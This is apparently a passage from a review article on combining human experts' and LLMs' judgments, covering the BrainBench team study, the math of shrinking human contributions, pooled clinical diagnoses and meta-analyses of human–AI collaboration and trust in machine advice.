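Yáñez and colleagues conclude that humans can still contribute to a team whose machines outperform them. They add that this contribution may shrink as LLMs improve, since a forecaster that was never wrong would not need teammates. They suspect that humans and LLMs will still be able to team up effectively on some tasks for the foreseeable future.

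Luo made a broader case for humans in Smith's *How AI Tools Are Shaping the Future of Neuroscience*, an interview for the news site Technology Networks about the earlier BrainBench study. Luo said that LLMs should "augment rather than override human expertise", because their training data contains biases. Luo also said that scientists should keep their autonomy in decisions and know when to accept a prediction and when to challenge it, and called direct experimental evidence irreplaceable. The hope is that forecasts will help scientists choose among experiments when they can't run them all.

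### Three roles for a human

A scientist can supply one of the judgments behind a forecast, make the final decision, or oversee the machine. The BrainBench study of human-machine teams tests only whether experts are useful in the first role.

In those teams, the regression determines the final answer. Suppose an expert is right 69.8% of the time, the average for these test cases, and an LLM 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, they disagree on about 38% of cases, and the regression has to select one of their answers each time. The team does better than either member alone because the regression sometimes selects the other member's answer. So the result doesn't support giving the scientist a veto, since an expert who insisted on their own answer in every disagreement would bring the team's accuracy back down to 69.8%.

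The final decision also depends on things a forecast leaves out. Suppose a team is 95% sure that the drug in the maze example increases firing. One laboratory might run the experiment because the drug looks promising, and another might skip it because the result would teach them little. Luo talks about finding the most promising experiments, while Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, suggests concentrating research where AI forecasts are uncertain, especially if the answer could change a policy. These two approaches can rank the same experiments in opposite orders, and a more accurate forecast doesn't settle which one to follow or who should choose.

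Overseeing a machine means noticing when it stops working as expected, for example because new questions no longer resemble the past cases used to fit the weights. Researchers could test this skill by planting faults in an LLM's forecasts and counting how many the experts catch. Someone could be good at catching faults and still be a mediocre forecaster, or the other way round.

### How the room for humans shrinks

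A simple calculation shows how quickly a better machine leaves humans with less to contribute. Assume that there are two options, that the human and the machine make independent errors, and that the machine is equally confident in every case. If the human is right with probability h and the machine with probability m, then when they disagree, the human is right with probability

P = h(1 − m) / (h(1 − m) + m(1 − h))

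The experts on BrainBench were right 81.9% of the time when they were highly confident. When a highly confident expert disagrees with a machine that is 80% accurate, the expert is right about 53% of the time, so the team should follow the expert. The expert is right in only 33% of disagreements with a machine that is 90% accurate, and in about 8.5% with one that is 98% accurate.

Even at 80% the gain is small. Experts gave only 144 of their 503 answers with high confidence, so following them in those cases would raise the team's accuracy from 80% to about 80.5%. A machine that was right more than 81.9% of the time would gain nothing from these experts, unless answers in some part of the slider's high-confidence range are more accurate than that.

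The result is different if the machine's confidence varies. Suppose a machine with 98% accuracy is right 99.5% of the time on 95 cases out of 100, and only 70% of the time on the other five, where its confidence is low. If a highly confident expert disagrees with it on one of those five, the expert is right about 66% of the time. If such an expert judged all five, the team's accuracy would rise from 98.0% to 98.6%. That would remove about 30% of the machine's errors, and the laboratory would need to ask for help with only five cases in 100. In practice the gain would probably be smaller, because questions that are hard for the machine may be hard for the expert too.

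Special knowledge also helps. A researcher who has seen unpublished pilot data might be right 99% of the time, and would be right in about 67% of disagreements with a machine that is right 98% of the time. The regression on BrainBench could not use this knowledge, because it treats a slider setting of 90 the same whether it comes from pilot data or a hunch. To use it, a team would have to record why the expert is confident as well as how confident they are.

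### Newer models

Llama 2 dates from 2023, and Yáñez and colleagues deliberately chose it over stronger models available even then. Several studies from 2026 test how well newer LLMs predict research findings, but they rarely include humans.

Vivalt gave LLMs the plans that economists register before running a trial and asked the models to predict the effect sizes. The results came out after the models' knowledge cutoffs. On 862 questions from 21 papers, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a median error of 0.053 standard deviations, compared with 0.082 for predicting the average effect from the other papers. The models also gave a range for each effect that should contain the true result 80% of the time. For five of the six models, the ranges contained it between 74.7% and 82.9% of the time, and wider ranges generally went with larger errors. So these LLMs' confidence is informative. Vivalt did not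 collect human forecasts, so we don't know whether humans would make different mistakes.

In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) asked LLMs how 269 proposed changes to machine-learning programs would affect the programs' scores, a question closer to the two-way choice on BrainBench. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did best, correctly predicting whether the score would go up or down for 82% of the changes. Its predictions explained only about half of the variation in the size of the effect. Bansal and colleagues conclude that LLMs can help decide which experiments to run first but can't yet replace running them. The 18% of directions that Opus 5.5 got wrong leave plenty of errors for a human to correct, but this study had no human forecasters either.

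SciPredict, the test with questions from physics, biology and chemistry, provides direct evidence about human judgment. Sehwag and colleagues asked both experts and LLMs to rate, from 1 to 5, how feasible it was to predict each result without running the experiment. The experts' accuracy was about 5% on the questions they rated lowest and about 80% on those they rated highest. The LLMs' accuracy stayed near 20% whatever rating they gave. But the LLMs were more accurate on the questions that the experts considered predictable.

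This suggests that an expert can help without giving an answer, by showing which of the LLM's predictions to trust. The confidence-weighted model has no term for this, but one could add the expert's rating multiplied by the LLM's signed confidence, which would make the LLM's answer count for more on predictable questions. The finding is limited because the LLMs in the study, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, are no longer the newest, and because they stated their confidence in words or numbers, which may be less informative than perplexity differences or the ranges that Vivalt used.

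Outside science, pooling human and LLM judgments has sometimes done worse than using the better source alone. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) reports a forecasting tournament about new ventures in which the best LLM was Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Combining its predictions with those of the best human gave a correlation of 0.67 with the outcomes, lower than Gemini achieved alone. *ForecastGym* (2026) mixes the forecasts of four LLMs with prices from a prediction market, where traders bet on events, and there the market did better alone. Its Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, was 0.176, where lower is better. A mix with 20% weight on the LLMs scored 0.179, and the best LLM scored 0.217.

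Both studies show that combining a good forecaster with a weaker one can produce worse forecasts than the good one makes alone, but neither refutes the BrainBench result. The tournament used standard voting and averaging rules, and the market mixes used weights fixed in advance, whereas a regression fitted to past cases could have given the weaker forecaster almost no weight.

### Pooled medical diagnoses

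Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test of pooling in medicine. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, they combined 40,762 diagnoses by physicians with the answers of five LLMs on 2,133 written cases. Each physician or LLM could list several possible diseases in order of probability. The first disease on a list got a full point, the second half a point, the third a third of a point, and so on. The researchers multiplied these points by a weight for each source, based on its accuracy on other cases, and added up the results for each disease. All the physicians shared one weight, as the humans did on BrainBench.

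Four of the five LLMs did better than the average physician, yet adding a single physician improved every one of them. The best LLM gained least and the worst gained most, as one would expect if humans have less to add as LLMs improve. The gain came from physicians and LLMs making different errors. Depending on the LLM, the correct disease was missing from its list in 34% to 54% of cases, and in 30% to 38% of those cases an individual physician had listed it.

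Diagnosis also suits pooling better than BrainBench does. Each BrainBench question has only one wrong answer, so two team members who are both wrong must have picked the same option. In diagnosis there are tens of thousands of diseases to choose from, so a physician and an LLM that are both wrong can name different ones. Because wrong diagnoses tend to differ while right ones match, agreement is strong evidence that a diagnosis is right, even without confidence ratings. Open-ended scientific forecasts would share this advantage if someone could reliably match answers that mean the same thing.

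The LLMs in this study, which include Llama 2 and GPT-4, are also old. The editors of the case collection may have favored cases with educational value, so Zöller and colleagues treat the gains as an upper bound on what to expect in a clinic. They leave open whether showing the pooled list to the physician in charge would improve the final diagnosis.

### People working alongside machines

In most real uses of AI, a person sees the AI's suggestion and then decides. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) analyzed 106 experiments from 74 papers that compared humans alone, AI alone and the two together. In over 95% of the combined systems, the human made the final decision.

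On average, the human and AI together did better than the human alone, but worse than the better of the two by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The result depended heavily on which of the two was better alone. The combination outperformed the human by 0.46 standard deviations when the human was better, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better, as it is on BrainBench.

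Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse at a task are also worse at judging when to trust themselves. They point to experiments by Cabrera and colleagues that used the same design for different tasks. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and people with AI 69%. At identifying birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and people with AI 90%. With a fitted formula, people don't have to judge when to trust themselves, which may be why weaker humans could still help on BrainBench. Unlike the regression, people may not use confidence the same way every time. This may also explain why showing people the AI's confidence made no significant difference in the meta-analysis, even though removing confidence hurt the BrainBench teams.

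Two medical trials fit the overall pattern. In *From Tool to Teammate*, 70 clinicians worked with a version of GPT that compared its assessment with theirs and commented on the differences. They scored 85% or 82%, depending on whether the AI or the clinician went first, against 75% with their usual resources. The AI alone scored 90%, but its lead over the clinicians working with it was not statistically significant. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial with 50 physicians in which access to an LLM barely changed the median score, which was 76% with it and 74% without. The LLM alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without access.

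Judging whether published research is reproducible is a task closer to scientific forecasting. In *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) found that in quantitative social science, teams of people with AI help did better than teams led by AI, but no better than teams without AI.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, argue that the meta-analysis makes collaboration look worse than it needs to be. They found that participants were told the correct answers in only 10 of its 74 studies. The typical study had a single session of about 30 trials without practice, which leaves people little chance to learn when the machine is reliable.

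When people got both this feedback and explanations of the AI's output, the combination tended to outperform the better of the person or the AI alone, by 0.30 standard deviations. With explanations but no feedback, it fell short by 0.31. The shortfall is better supported, because the estimate with feedback rests on only 24 of the 370 comparisons and has a 95% interval from −0.18 to 0.48. None of the studies varied feedback within an experiment, so other differences between the studies could explain the pattern.

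Berger and colleagues also note that feedback helps less when it is noisy or late. This is a problem for scientists, who may wait years to find out whether a forecast was right. Practicing on published results, as on BrainBench, would give them immediate feedback. Stefan Herzog, who co-led the reanalysis, adds in Max Planck Neuroscience's *Human learning is an underestimated factor in the success of human–AI teams* (2026) that a chatbot's own answers can't serve as feedback because they may be wrong.

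### How people weigh machine advice

*In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (Jonathon Love, not Bradley Love, with Gronau and colleagues, 2024) measured how much people move towards a machine's advice. The 89 participants estimated the share of blue and orange in a display, saw a recommendation, gave a second estimate, and then saw the correct answer. The weight they gave the advice was 0 if they ignored it and 1 if they adopted it completely.

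The recommendations were accurate at first, became much worse, and then recovered. The last column below gives the weight that would have minimized squared errors, assuming errors are independent and people's errors follow a bell curve.

| Phase | Error of first estimate | Error of advice | Error of second estimate | Weight given to advice | Best weight (rough) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate advice | 3.06 | 0.75 | 1.58 | 0.57 | 0.95 |
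| Poor advice | 2.91 | 5.00 | 2.75 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Accurate again | 2.75 | 0.75 | 1.79 | 0.46 | 0.94 |

People relied far too little on good advice, and their second estimates were about twice as far from the truth as the advice itself. After a phase of bad advice, they trusted the advice even less than before, although it was again as accurate as at the start.

But they handled the poor advice well. A formula using the best weight from the first phase would have continued to rely on the machine, and its average error in the second phase would have been nearly 5 points, compared with their 2.75. This is some evidence that people can be useful overseers when they find out the correct answers quickly. With a regression, someone has to notice the change and refit the weights.

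Working with a machine can also affect the confidence ratings that a formula relies on. PsyPost, a psychology news site, reports on an experiment by Rémi Sanchez and colleagues in which 14 people judged the direction of moving dots. Participants were less confident and switched to their partner's answer more often when they believed the partner was a machine rather than a person, although neither their own accuracy nor the partner's differed. The sample is very small, but if experts lower their ratings because they know an LLM is on the team, the weights in a method like the one used on BrainBench will no longer be right, because they were fitted to earlier ratings.

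Collecting the experts' answers before they see the machine's would avoid part of this problem. It would not help if they had formed their opinions with an LLM, and a scientist today may well have already discussed the question with a chatbot. That might make the scientist more accurate, but it would also make their errors more like the machine's, so the team would gain less from combining their answers.
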